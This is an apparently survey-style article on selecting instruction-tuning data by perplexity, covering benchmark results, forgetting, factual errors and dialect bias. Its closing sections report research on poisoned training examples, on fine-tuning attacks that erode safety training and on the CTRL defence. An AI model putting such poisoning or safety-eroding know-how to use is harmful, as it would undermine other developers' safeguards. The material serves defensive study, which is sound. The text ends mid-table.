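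The largest test so far is from 2026. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, collected 33 solutions to each of 5,000 mathematics problems, three from each of 11 teachers, and selected one per problem for each of five base models. These are the average scores on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Selection | Qwen3-14B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
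|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.2 | 22.1 | 45.7 | 53.9 | 27.9 |
| Lowest average loss | 73.4 | 23.5 | 46.4 | 53.3 | 28.9 |
| Lowest rank-surprisal ratio | 78.6 | 28.5 | 53.2 | 61.4 | 34.8 |

Choosing the answer with the lowest loss, as GRAPE does, beat random selection for four of the five models, but by more than 1.5 points for only one. Choosing by rank-surprisal ratio did much better. This ratio divides the sum of the tokens' ranks by the sum of their losses, where the most probable token at each position has rank 1. A token with probability 0.6 and rank 1 has a ratio of 1.96, one with probability 0.1 and rank 3 has a ratio of 1.30, and one with probability 0.001 and rank 100 has a ratio of 14.5. The lowest ratios therefore go to solutions that the model would probably not write but whose tokens still rank near the top of its predictions. Yang and colleagues capped ranks at 100,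 and lowering the cap to 50 reduced the ratio's average correlation with training results from 0.86 to 0.70.

*Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) selected one correct solution per problem using either the base target model's probabilities or those the teacher assigned when it wrote the solutions. Over five mathematics benchmarks, the target model's scores were better by 0.61 points with one teacher and 0.34 with another. In programming, the teacher's scores were better by 0.43 points (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.97). The teacher's probabilities need no further computation if they were saved, so such small differences may not justify running the target model over every candidate.

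### Choosing the instruction instead

The reverse method holds the response fixed and ranks candidate instructions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing the Power of David against Goliath*, used passages from Wikipedia and the web as responses. They had a model write several instructions for each passage and kept the one that gave the passage the lowest perplexity.

Unlike in GRAPE's comparison, the passage's wording cannot affect the ranking, because its perplexity without an instruction is the same for every candidate. The top-ranked instruction therefore also has the lowest perplexity ratio, or IFD. Li and colleagues kept pairs with high ratios, but they were comparing different pairs to find difficult ones. For a single passage, a low ratio means that the instruction matches it closely.

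The selected instructions raised LLaMA-7B's score on a long-form writing test from 18.0 to 21.0. Wang and colleagues also generated instructions for the short answers in existing language-processing datasets. Selecting among these instructions raised the score on a benchmark of similar tasks from 40.3 to 45.0, slightly above the 44.0 achieved with the original human-written instructions. Both scores measure overlap with reference answers, so they are only a rough guide to quality.

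### Smaller changes and less forgetting

The usual explanation for these gains is that probable tokens produce small training updates, so familiar responses change the model less. This should reduce catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities from pretraining during fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues offer little direct support for this. They measured how far the parameters moved during training on the most and least probable responses. The distances were 8.006 and 8.029 for Mistral, 8.196 and 8.202 for Llama, and 8.426 and 8.467 for Qwen. Differences of less than half a percent are unlikely to explain gaps of five or six points in average scores, although parameter changes of the same size can have different effects.

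Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, tested forgetting more directly. They trained two instruction-tuned models on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and measured the change in accuracy on other tasks. The models learned from human solutions, their own rephrasings of those solutions, or their own correct answers. In a fourth version, the models still saw the full human solutions as context, but training ignored every token with a perplexity above 2.5, roughly a quarter of them.

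| Training responses | Gemma 2 2B: size of parameter change | Gemma 2 2B: other tasks | Llama 3 8B: size of parameter change | Llama 3 8B: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 5.69 | −38.2% | 17.75 | −34.7% |
| Rephrased solutions | 5.78 | −3.2% | 7.31 | −5.3% |
| Model's own answers | 4.03 | −8.1% | 6.53 | +3.1% |
| Human solutions, improbable tokens ignored | 0.45 | +0.4% | 0.55 | −0.2% |

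These results strongly support the claim that training on familiar text causes less forgetting, but not the claim that smaller parameter changes are the reason. Training on rephrased solutions changed Gemma's parameters slightly more than training on human solutions did, yet caused less than a tenth as much forgetting. Wu and colleagues also trained Llama on the human solutions with regularisation, which restrains parameter changes. In three settings, the parameters changed by 0.54 to 0.75, close to the 0.55 measured when training ignored improbable tokens, but accuracy on other tasks still fell by 3.5% to 11.2%.

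Much of the forgetting also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Reducing it two-hundredfold cut Llama's loss on other tasks from 34.7% to 1.6%, even with the human solutions. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing pretraining text, or text the model generated itself, into the fine-tuning data also reduces forgetting. Developers can therefore limit forgetting without choosing the most familiar responses.

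### When the wrong answer is more probable

Suppose the candidates for "Why is the sky blue?" include these two, with invented but plausible scores:

| Response | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| "The sky is blue because it reflects the colour of the sea." | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| "Rayleigh scattering by air molecules varies inversely with the fourth power of wavelength." | 2.1 | 8.2 |

An instruction might have one wrong answer that repeats a common belief in ordinary words and one correct answer that is less probable because it uses technical terms. Ranking these two by probability always selects the wrong answer, while random selection would pick the correct one half the time.

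Just and colleagues give a condition under which this must happen. Take a correct and a wrong response with m tokens each, of which N carry the reasoning. Suppose the wrong response's log-probability is lower by at most Δ on each reasoning token and higher by at least δ on every other token. The wrong response then has the higher average whenever

$$m > \frac{N(\Delta + \delta)}{\delta}$$

Suppose the correct response has a log-probability advantage of Δ = 4 per token on five reasoning tokens, and the wrong response has an advantage of δ = 0.1 per token everywhere else. If the two responses are equally long, the wrong one has lower perplexity once they exceed 205 tokens, because its slight advantage in fluency adds up over the rest of the text.

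Most published methods therefore check correctness before ranking. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* used only solutions with correct final answers, as did Just and colleagues. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) also filters for correctness first, then selects the solution the target model could most easily have produced itself. *Context-CoT* (2026) uses a rubric to check that the reasoning is correct and faithful before it considers the target model. Yang and colleagues apparently left wrong solutions in their pool, since they compared their score with the teachers' accuracy as predictors of training results.

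A correct final answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. When Ren and colleagues trained Mistral on its own answers to ECQA questions, keeping only those that passed the answer check, the model scored 58.6, compared with 68.0 after training on human explanations. Many of its answers reached the right option through poor reasoning, which is easy on a multiple-choice question.

Open-ended requests often have no final answer to check. Zhang and colleagues applied no correctness filter of their own to the Tulu and OLMo data. They took only the better response in each pair from the preference data. That response may still be wrong, and GRAPE can then select it over a correct answer from another source.

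## Why low perplexity does not show that an example is useful

An example is useful if training on it makes the model better at something the developer cares about. Perplexity measures only how well the scoring model already predicts the text. Many examples have low perplexity even though training on them teaches the model nothing or teaches it a mistake, and some good examples have high perplexity only because the scoring model was trained on little similar text.

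### Material the model has already mastered

The question "What is the capital of France?" with the answer "Paris" has low perplexity under any competent model because the model would have given that answer anyway, so training on this example changes the model very little.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured the effect of training only on such facts. They asked a base model, PaLM 2-S, short factual questions, using ten different prompts for each question, and sorted the questions by how reliably the model answered them. They then trained separate copies of the model on equally large sets from each category and tested them on new questions. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly when training stopped at the best point and after 50 passes over the data.

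| Facts used for training | Stopped early | 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Model's top answer always right | 40.5 | 40.0 |
| Top answer sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2 | 35.4 |
| Never right | 37.5 | 25.8 |
| Natural mixture of all four | 43.5 | 41.8 |

Training on facts the model had already mastered gave a score three points lower than training on facts it knew less reliably. Most of the gap came from test questions that the model had previously answered correctly only some of the time, where accuracy was 60.1% compared with 69.9%. Both trained versions scored above 98% on questions the model had already mastered. The natural mixture of facts, which random selection would produce, did as well as the best category when training stopped early.

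These results do not support keeping the high-perplexity examples instead. Training on facts that the model never got right gave the lowest score, and after 50 passes the copy trained on them answered only 55.8% of the mastered questions correctly. Gekhman and colleagues also sorted the facts by the model's answers, not by perplexity, so their categories match a perplexity ranking only roughly.

Examples the model has already mastered can still be useful because they can teach the format of a task. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a follow-up study, treats accuracy on training facts the model already knew as a measure of how well it has learned the format. Once the model has learned the format, more examples of the same kind add little.

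### Boilerplate, repetition and memorised text

Suppose the substance of a response is 20 tokens with a probability of 0.3 each. Those tokens alone have a perplexity of 3.33. If the writer adds 60 tokens of stock greetings and offers of further help, with a probability of 0.98 each, the perplexity of the whole response falls to 1.37. A filter that favors low perplexity now ranks the response much higher, although the answer is no better.

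Stock phrasing is easier for language models to predict. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) studied templates, sequences of parts of speech that recur in a model's output. Early in OLMo's pretraining, average perplexity fell to about 200 on six-token stretches that matched a template, but only to about 500 on randomly chosen stretches.

Markup can also lower perplexity without making an example more useful. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied crawler tarpits, websites that trap AI companies' web crawlers with machine-generated pages. Some of these pages contain randomly assembled text but still have low perplexity when their HTML tags are left in, because the tags are predictable. Removing the tags roughly doubled the median perplexity of every tarpit collection and raised it above the filter's cut-off. Web pipelines strip HTML before filtering, so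 they catch most of this material. But developers may want to keep markup such as tables and JSON in instruction data, where it would continue to lower perplexity.

Repetition also lowers perplexity, as Wang, Deng and colleagues found. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an extreme example. Of the 8,310 snippets of human writing it scored, each 50 characters long, the two with the lowest perplexity were rows of underscores.

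Memorised text is predictable because the model has seen the exact words before. When Li and colleagues scored the opening sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* with its instruction, a typical token had a probability of about 0.97, so training on it would change the model very little. However, low perplexity is weak evidence of memorisation. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) searched a model's training data for every six-token window in low-perplexity passages the model had generated, and found exact matches for only 40% of the windows.

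These studies measured scores and did not train models on the low-scoring text. It is reasonable to infer that boilerplate, loops and memorised passages make poor instruction data, but this inference lacks the kind of direct test that Gekhman and colleagues ran for mastered facts.

### Fluent factual errors

A 100-token answer about the solar system names Saturn, instead of Jupiter, as the largest planet. If every token in the correct version has a probability of 0.8, its perplexity is 1/0.8, or 1.25. Suppose that the wrong planet has a probability of only 0.01 and that the other 99 tokens stay at 0.8. The perplexity is then

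$$\exp\left(-\frac{99\log 0.8 + \log 0.01}{100}\right) = 1.31$$

The model assigns the wrong word a probability 80 times lower than the right one, but the perplexity score barely changes. A correct answer in slightly less predictable wording, with a probability of 0.76 for every token, would have a perplexity of 1.32 and rank below the wrong answer.

Replacing a token of probability p with one of probability q multiplies the perplexity of an N-token response by (p/q) to the power 1/N. The same error would raise the perplexity of a 10-token answer from 1.25 to 1.94, but that of a 1,000-token answer only to 1.26. A single error is therefore hardest for a filter to detect in a long response. This example also understates the problem, because it assumes that the model knows the right answer and does not favour a common misconception.

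*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) measures how well perplexity separates right from wrong answers generated by models. It uses AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across eight sets of questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.78 for a Mistral model and from 0.50 to 0.72 for a Falcon model. Perplexity did best on Mistral's answers to simple arithmetic problems and trivia, and no better than guessing on Falcon's answers to one set of factual questions.

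*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) suggests a reason for the weak results. Across 16 models, perplexity and similar scores differed between answers that stayed the same when the prompt changed and answers that did not, but they did not differ reliably between correct and incorrect answers. Low perplexity may therefore mean that the model would give the same answer if the prompt changed, whether or not that answer is true.

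The same problem appears in longer text. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning with a version designed to limit what the model learns about any one training example. The privacy-protected models often wrote text with lower perplexity, but less of what they wrote was accurate. Across individual texts on scientific topics, perplexity did not predict accuracy. In all these studies, the models wrote the text themselves, whereas errors in instruction data may come from people or other models and could be easier or harder to detect.

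There is also a mathematical result on how averaging hides mistakes. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, studied a task in which a model has to copy a string of zeros and ones. They assume a common type of Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, that can copy one sequence correctly at every length, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ. They prove that at every sufficiently large length there is another string that the model copies wrongly, although its average loss is below

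$$-\log(1-\gamma) + \epsilon$$

where ε can be as small as one likes. With γ = 0.01, the perplexity of the miscopied string can come as close as one likes to 1.01. The proof uses the fact that the model's predictions for two long, nearly identical strings become almost the same. One wrong bit then adds a limited loss, which the average spreads over an ever longer string.

Veličković and colleagues illustrated this by testing a small Transformer and Gemma 3 4B, a general language model, on a string of zeros and the same string ending in a 1. As the strings grew longer, their perplexities converged, while the probability of copying the final 1 correctly fell sharply. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

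Here the text is right and the model is wrong, the reverse of the Saturn example. A low score therefore does not even show that the model has mastered an example, because the model may predict every token except the one that matters. Training may not correct the mistake either. Veličković and colleagues show that if the loss on the sequence the model copies correctly goes to zero, the training signal from the one it miscopies vanishes too.

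### Unfamiliar dialects, languages and fields

A filter that keeps low-perplexity examples can discard good examples as well as keep bad ones. A clear and correct explanation in African American English may have higher perplexity than the same explanation in standard English because the scoring model was trained on less text like it.

*Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that DeepMind's Gopher models assigned higher perplexity to tweets associated with African American speakers than to tweets associated with white speakers at every model size. Larger models predicted both groups of tweets better, but the gap did not close. The two groups could also differ in topic, so dialect may not account for all of the gap. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) controls for this better by comparing matched versions of the same text in the two dialects. A developer could check a scoring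 model in the same way before using it as a filter.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 pretraining data filters, including one based on perplexity under a small language model trained on Wikipedia. On web pages, 13 of the 16 were more likely to remove text that a classifier labelled as African American Language than text it labelled as mainstream white English. This supports a concern about quality filters in general, but the count alone does not show whether the perplexity filter was one of the 13.

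The classifier also mislabels many pages. The test used pages to which it gave a probability of at least 0.8 of being African American Language. Deas and colleagues asked three speakers of African American Language to check pages from C4. The speakers found identifiable features of it in only 31% of pages with probabilities from 0.8 to 0.9, and in 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the mislabelled pages were lists of search terms and musicians' names, so some of what the filters removed may have been junk.

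For languages that are rare in the training data, the argument is based on reasoning rather than direct evidence. A scoring model trained mostly on English should predict a good Welsh answer less well than a good English one, and so give it higher perplexity. But tokenizers often split text in these languages into more tokens, which lowers perplexity. Which effect is larger depends on the model and the language.

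Specialist subject matter can raise or lower perplexity. The high-perplexity part of CCNet includes jargon-heavy forums, which suggests that a filter that removes high-perplexity examples would also lose sound answers on specialist subjects. By contrast, *Mixture-of-Skills* (2024) found that mathematics data usually had lower perplexity than its other datasets under three models, although a separate measure suggested that mathematics was harder to learn. Formulas follow strict rules, so many of their symbols are easy to predict even when the problem is hard. A filter that keeps low-perplexity examples could therefore select a large amount of mathematics without finding better examples.

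### Selecting from large pools

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested filters on a pool close in size to those developers use. It had 5.8 million examples from the datasets behind Tülu 2, an open instruction-tuned model, with about 71% from OpenOrca and 23% from two FLAN collections. They also used a random sample of 200,000 of these examples.

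For each of seven tasks, they selected 10,000 examples from each pool, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on them for two passes, and tested it on that task. The tasks covered knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, questions in several languages, programming, reading comprehension and chat. They also selected 326,000 examples to train a single model for all seven tasks. The table gives the average scores.

| Selection | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
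|---|---|---|---|
| High perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| High IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

RDS+ selects examples by their similarity to a small set of examples from the target task. It runs the model on each example and averages the model's hidden states (the internal values computed for each token), giving later tokens more weight. It then keeps the examples in the pool whose averages are closest to those of the target examples. This takes one forward pass per example, so it needs about as much compute as perplexity scoring with the same model.

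RDS+ uses information about the target task, which a perplexity filter does not. Random selection doesn't use that information either, so it is the fairer comparison. High-perplexity selection did worse than random selection on six of the seven tasks with the smaller pool. Middle-perplexity selection was only 1.5 points behind random selection on average, and more than half of that gap came from the chat test, AlpacaEval. The scores for the filters come from single training runs, so a gap of that size may not be reliable.

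Enlarging the pool lowered the score of high-perplexity selection by 3.8 points, with the number of training examples unchanged. If perplexity measured usefulness well, a larger pool would help, because the top 10,000 examples would be better. But 10,000 examples are the top 5% of the smaller pool and only the top 0.17% of the larger one. Suppose that 0.2% of each pool is junk with the highest perplexities. The smaller pool then has 400 junk examples, which make up 4% of the selection. The larger pool has about 11,600, enough to fill the whole selection.

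The results for high perplexity fit this explanation. When Ivison and colleagues kept about 5% of a pool, high-perplexity selection scored 6.7 points below random selection with 10,000 examples kept and 7.9 points below with 326,000. When they kept 0.17%, it scored 10.3 points below. Middle-perplexity selection lost only half a point with the larger pool, as expected if its examples remained typical. RDS+ improved because a larger pool is likely to contain closer matches to the target examples, and its score on grade-school mathematics rose from 20.9 to 33.9.

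The kinds of data that each filter favours explain some of the other results. Perplexity almost certainly selected more FLAN data, and IFD more ShareGPT data, which consists of conversations with ChatGPT. Ivison and colleagues report this in an appendix caption, but their main text has the two reversed. FLAN's short answers tend to have high perplexities, and training on them would explain why high-perplexity selection scored only 4.3 on AlpacaEval, compared with 18.4 for random selection. High-IFD selection scored 45.9, the best result on that test with the smaller pool.

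IFD's poor average comes largely from SQuAD, the reading-comprehension test, where it scored 57.9 compared with 83.5 for random selection. SQuAD scores answers by their word overlap with a short reference answer, so a model that has learned to give long replies loses points even when it is right. Without SQuAD, high-IFD selection would have averaged 35.5 with the smaller pool, compared with 33.8 for random selection, and would also have been slightly ahead in the other two experiments. High-perplexity selection's poor average depends less on one test. Without AlpacaEval, where it did worst relative to random selection, it would still be more than five points behind with the smaller pool.

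### Why Yin and Rush found better results

Perplexity selection looked much better in Yin and Rush's experiments, where it came closest to LESS, the best method for a fixed number of training examples. This may be because they chose a different rule for each task, selecting mid-perplexity examples for MMLU and high-perplexity examples for BBH. Ivison and colleagues tested both rules on both tasks, so their results can be used to check that choice.

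| Test and rule | 10,000 from 200,000: filter, random | 10,000 from 5.8 million: filter, random | 326,000 from 5.8 million: filter, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, middle perplexity | 46.9, 45.8 | 46.1, 46.9 | 53.1, 52.2 |
| BBH, high perplexity | 33.8, 41.5 | 23.9, 42.1 | 39.4, 44.5 |

On MMLU, the middle part beat random selection in two of the three experiments, so the two studies broadly agree. On BBH, the high part did much worse than random selection in all three. The choice of rule may therefore explain the better results on MMLU, but it cannot explain the better results on BBH.

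Another possible explanation is that the scoring models differed. Yin and Rush describe theirs as task-tuned, whereas Ivison and colleagues used the base model unchanged. Yin and Rush's compute estimate doesn't show whether they fine-tuned the model. It includes only a single forward pass over the pool, but fine-tuning on 69 BBH examples would add so little compute that they could have left it out. Such fine-tuning should also lower the perplexity of text that resembles BBH, leaving the examples that resemble it least at the high end, so it is hard to see why it would help high-perplexity selection.

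Other differences between the two studies may matter more than the scoring model. Yin and Rush's pool had no examples from OpenOrca, and they trained for one pass instead of two, updating only a small set of added parameters. An experiment that changed only the scoring model could show how much it matters, but neither study included one.

### Coverage

Pandia and colleagues offer a different explanation for the failure of filters like these. They argue that selecting the hardest examples leaves out too many kinds of example. They compared random selection with five difficulty scores:

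- Perplexity, keeping the highest scores.
- Confidence, the probability that the model gives to the response, averaged over several passes of training. They kept the lowest scores.
- Variability, which is how much that probability changes between passes, keeping the highest.
- Variance of gradients, which measures how much the influence of the input words on the output changes during training, keeping the highest.
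- Pointwise V-usable information, which compares a model trained with the inputs and one trained without them. They kept the examples whose inputs helped least.

Pandia and colleagues selected between 1% and 75% of three multiple-choice datasets and trained Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on the selections. Random selection was consistently competitive with the other methods and often the best. Of those other methods, all except perplexity require training on the full dataset first, so they would not save compute in a single training run.

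To measure coverage, they sorted the examples into clusters by the target model's hidden states and compared the spread of the selection over the clusters with that of the full dataset. If P gives the share of the full dataset in each cluster and Q the share of the selection, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

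The divergence is zero when each cluster's share of the selection matches its share of the dataset. For a dataset split evenly between two clusters, the divergence is 0.10 if 90% of the selected examples come from one cluster and 0.22 if they all do.

Random selection had the lowest divergence in every setting. The rank correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90 across the six combinations of dataset and model, so selections with better coverage tended to produce better models. However, these correlations combine selections of different sizes. A 75% selection is bound to resemble the full dataset more than a 1% selection, and it also gives the model more to learn from. Size alone could produce much of the correlation, and Pandia and colleagues leave open whether coverage causes the higher accuracy.

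To select for coverage directly, they then divided the data into as many clusters as they wanted examples and drew one example at random from each. On the multiple-choice questions, this did about as well as random selection. They also tested this method on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a much more varied pool, with OLMo 2 7B as the target model.

| Test | Share kept | High perplexity | Random | Coverage |
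|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1% | 61.6 | 60.9 | 61.6 |
| MMLU | 10% | 61.6 | 61.6 | 62.7 |
| MMLU | 25% | 61.7 | 61.7 | 62.6 |
| BBH | 1% | 11.5 | 47.4 | 48.6 |
| BBH | 10% | 48.7 | 48.5 | 49.6 |
| BBH | 25% | 48.3 | 48.2 | 48.4 |
| HumanEval | 1% | 6.5 | 30.8 | 30.5 |
| HumanEval | 10% | 33.1 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| HumanEval | 25% | 31.4 | 37.5 | 40.2 |

High-perplexity selection failed badly on reasoning and programming when it kept only 1% of the pool, but it matched or slightly beat random selection at 10%. This again suggests that the most extreme examples do the most harm. Coverage selection beat random selection by about a point on MMLU, but its advantage is less clear elsewhere. On HumanEval, random selection scored 36.5 and coverage selection 31.8 when each kept 5% of the pool, and random selection's score varied by several points as the share grew.

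In the most direct test of perplexity, Pandia and colleagues combined the two methods by taking the highest-perplexity example from each cluster instead of a random one. This spread the selection over the clusters just as evenly, but it brought no gain and lowered accuracy in some cases when they kept little data. High-perplexity selection therefore has a weakness besides poor coverage. At least in these multiple-choice datasets, the least predictable example in a group of similar ones was no better than one drawn at random.

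### The untested low end

Neither Ivison and colleagues nor Pandia and colleagues tested selecting low-perplexity examples. Their results are evidence against keeping high-perplexity examples and weaker evidence against keeping those in the middle of the ranking. The results do not show whether selecting low-perplexity examples would do better or worse than selecting at random.

The low-perplexity examples are not necessarily better than average just because the high-perplexity examples are worse. They would be if the value of a training set were the average value of its examples. But if variety has a value of its own, as Pandia and colleagues argue, every narrow part of the ranking could do worse than a random selection from the whole.

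This is consistent with *InstructDiff*, where the low part beat random selection in three of four domains. *InstructDiff* kept 10% or 20% of small, single-domain pools. Selecting 10,000 examples from 5.8 million would go much further into the low end, where loops, boilerplate and memorised passages should be most common. It would probably also favour long responses, which could raise scores on AlpacaEval and lower them on SQuAD, as high-IFD selection did. Testing this would require new training runs but no new scoring, because both ends of the ranking come from the same perplexity scores.

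## Why low perplexity does not show that an example is safe

An example can raise a model's benchmark scores and still make the model more dangerous. There are three main risks:

- Openly harmful text, such as hate speech or detailed help with a crime, teaches the model to write more of the same.
- Planted examples come from someone who wants to change how other people's models behave. They may look like any other example in the pool.
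- Ordinary-looking examples can weaken safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Nobody intends this, and the examples contain nothing harmful.

Perplexity does not directly measure whether an example is harmful, was planted, or would weaken safety training. Harmfulness depends on what a text means, and a threat can be written in common words. Whether an example was planted depends on who wrote it and why. Its effect on safety training depends on how it changes the model's parameters, whereas perplexity only reflects how well the scoring model predicted the response beforehand. A filter can still remove unsafe examples if they are less predictable than the rest of the pool, but that varies with the pool and the scoring model.

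### Openly harmful text

Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, tested perplexity on web pages. They took a random 1% of the files in a Common Crawl snapshot from late 2020, which gave them about 5.8 million pages after filtering by language. They scored the pages by CCNet's method and split them into thirds. To find sexual and hateful content, they used word lists and two hate-speech classifiers, HateSonar and DELIMIT. The table shows the percentage of pages each method flagged. The figures for the middle third are calculated from the others, since the thirds are equal in size.

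| Method | Whole sample | Low perplexity | Middle | High perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 sexual terms | 1.36 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 3.11 |
| At least 10 sexual terms | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 1.98 |
| At least 3 hateful terms | 6.38 | 6.19 | 4.69 | 8.26 |
| At least 10 hateful terms | 1.16 | 1.17 | 0.61 | 1.70 |
| HateSonar | 4.02 | 3.47 | 3.50 | 5.09 |
| DELIMIT | 5.24 | 5.77 | 4.29 | 5.66 |

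Keeping only the low-perplexity third would have removed most of the sexual content but little of the hate speech. HateSonar flagged a slightly smaller share of pages in that third than in the whole sample, and DELIMIT flagged a slightly larger share. The middle third had the least hate speech by three of the four measures. Perplexity correlated weakly with all the detection methods.

One likely reason for the difference is that many sexual pages are lists of titles and search terms, which a model trained on Wikipedia predicts badly, while hate speech is often written in ordinary sentences. The hate-speech figures are rough because the methods flagged different pages and a word list cannot distinguish a racist article from an article about racism.

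Low perplexity can even be a warning sign if the scoring model was trained on harmful text. In *Perplexed by Quality*, Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model only on adult and harmful text, then kept the web pages with perplexity above a threshold, because a low score meant that a page resembled the harmful text. They report higher precision than with traditional classifiers.

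### When safe responses have the lowest perplexity

The best case for treating low perplexity as a sign of safety comes from Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Robustifying Safety-Aligned Large Language Models through Clean Data Curation*. They used a safety-trained version of Llama-3-8B to measure the perplexity of safe and harmful responses to harmful requests, and of ordinary instruction data from Alpaca, Dolly and a third dataset. The safe responses had the lowest perplexity, which makes sense because safety training had taught the model to write responses like these.

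Liu and colleagues reasoned that other text the model finds predictable might also reinforce its preference for safe responses. Their method, CTRL, rewrites ordinary responses to lower their perplexity:

1. Give a language model an instruction and its response, and ask it to revise the response from another perspective.
2. Generate revisions at 25 combinations of two settings that control randomness.
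3. Discard revisions that have become much less readable or helpful.
4. Keep the three with the lowest perplexity and revise those again, for five rounds in all.

CTRL includes the third step because perplexity alone does not ensure that a revision is meaningful or contains useful knowledge. To measure readability, CTRL labels each word in a sentence with its part of speech and finds the closest match among more than 50,000 human-written sentences. If the best match shares 8 of a sentence's 10 labels in the same order, the score is 0.8. For helpfulness, a model rates the response on relevance, clarity, comprehensiveness and useful knowledge, but neither check covers harmful content.

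Liu and colleagues tested CTRL in two situations. In the first, 5% of the training data was harmful, and they added an equal amount of revised text. In the second, they trained the model on data that included revised text before an attacker fine-tuned it on 50 harmful examples. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered with harmful information.

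| Situation | Llama-3-8B: without CTRL, with CTRL | Llama-2-7B: without CTRL, with CTRL |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 training examples, 5% harmful | 74.2, 13.7 | 82.7, 28.1 |
| Later fine-tuning on 50 harmful examples | 95.2, 43.1 | 97.9, 56.3 |

With 2,000 training examples, the rate for Llama-3-8B fell from 81.5% to 23.5%, the 71% reduction that Liu and colleagues highlight. CTRL helped less with a weaker model, ChatGLM-6B, where the rate after the later attack fell only from 100% to 83.5%. Attackers overcame the protection by using more harmful examples.

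These are large effects, but the experiments do not show that low perplexity caused them. Liu and colleagues only compared results with and without CTRL, and did not test revisions chosen at random. If the target model wrote its own revisions, as seems likely, training on them may have preserved its refusals because text in a model's own style causes less forgetting.

A test with safety examples comes closest to a proper control. Adding unrevised safety examples to the 2,000-example mixture apparently left Llama-3-8B with an attack success rate of 20.9%. Revising them with CTRL lowered the rate to 9.6%, so revision helped even when the subject matter stayed the same. But the unrevised safety examples did slightly better than revised ordinary text, which had a rate of 23.5%.

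*Data to Defense* (2024) presents a similar method that *raises* the perplexity of ordinary text to add safety content. It reports that models gave responsible answers in up to 100% of cases despite attacks. If revising text to either raise or lower its perplexity can protect a model, the protection probably does not come from perplexity itself.

CTRL also differs from a filter because it rewrites responses and adds them to the training data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that low-perplexity text is not always safe. Even a safety-trained model can assign low perplexity to a harmful answer, because a very improbable opening such as "Sure" barely raises the average per-token loss of a long, otherwise predictable answer.

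*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) describes a related problem in which filtering can greatly change which documents a model generates while barely affecting its average loss per token. If a model becomes half as likely to generate a 500-token document, the document's total loss rises by log 2, or 0.69, but its average loss per token rises by only 0.0014.

The pattern that Liu and colleagues found comes from safety training, so it may not hold for a base model. A base model has not been trained to favor refusals such as "I cannot fulfil your request", and it may predict instructions for a crime as well as it predicts any other how-to article. If it gives each token of the refusal a probability of 0.4 and each token of the instructions 0.5, the harmful instructions have the lower perplexity, at 2.0 compared with 2.5 for the refusal. The pretraining data of recent base models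 probably includes many chatbot refusals, which would lower the perplexity of refusals. A developer would therefore need to check which kind of response has lower perplexity under each scoring model.

### Planted examples

Planted text can be more predictable than the data around it. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), biased responses had an average perplexity of 7.8 and benign ones 14.1, as scored by an instruction-tuned model with 27 billion parameters. Li, Chen and colleagues found in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) that filtering by *Superfiltering*'s perplexity ratio could raise the share of toxic examples, because it removed benign data faster. For example, if a pool has 950 benign and 50 toxic examples and a filter removes 90% of the benign ones but only 80% of the toxic ones, the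 toxic share rises from 5% to 9.5%.

### Ordinary data that weakens refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that a developer can weaken safety training by accident. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models for one pass over Alpaca or Dolly, gave them 330 harmful requests, and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of answers with the worst rating.

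| Target model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
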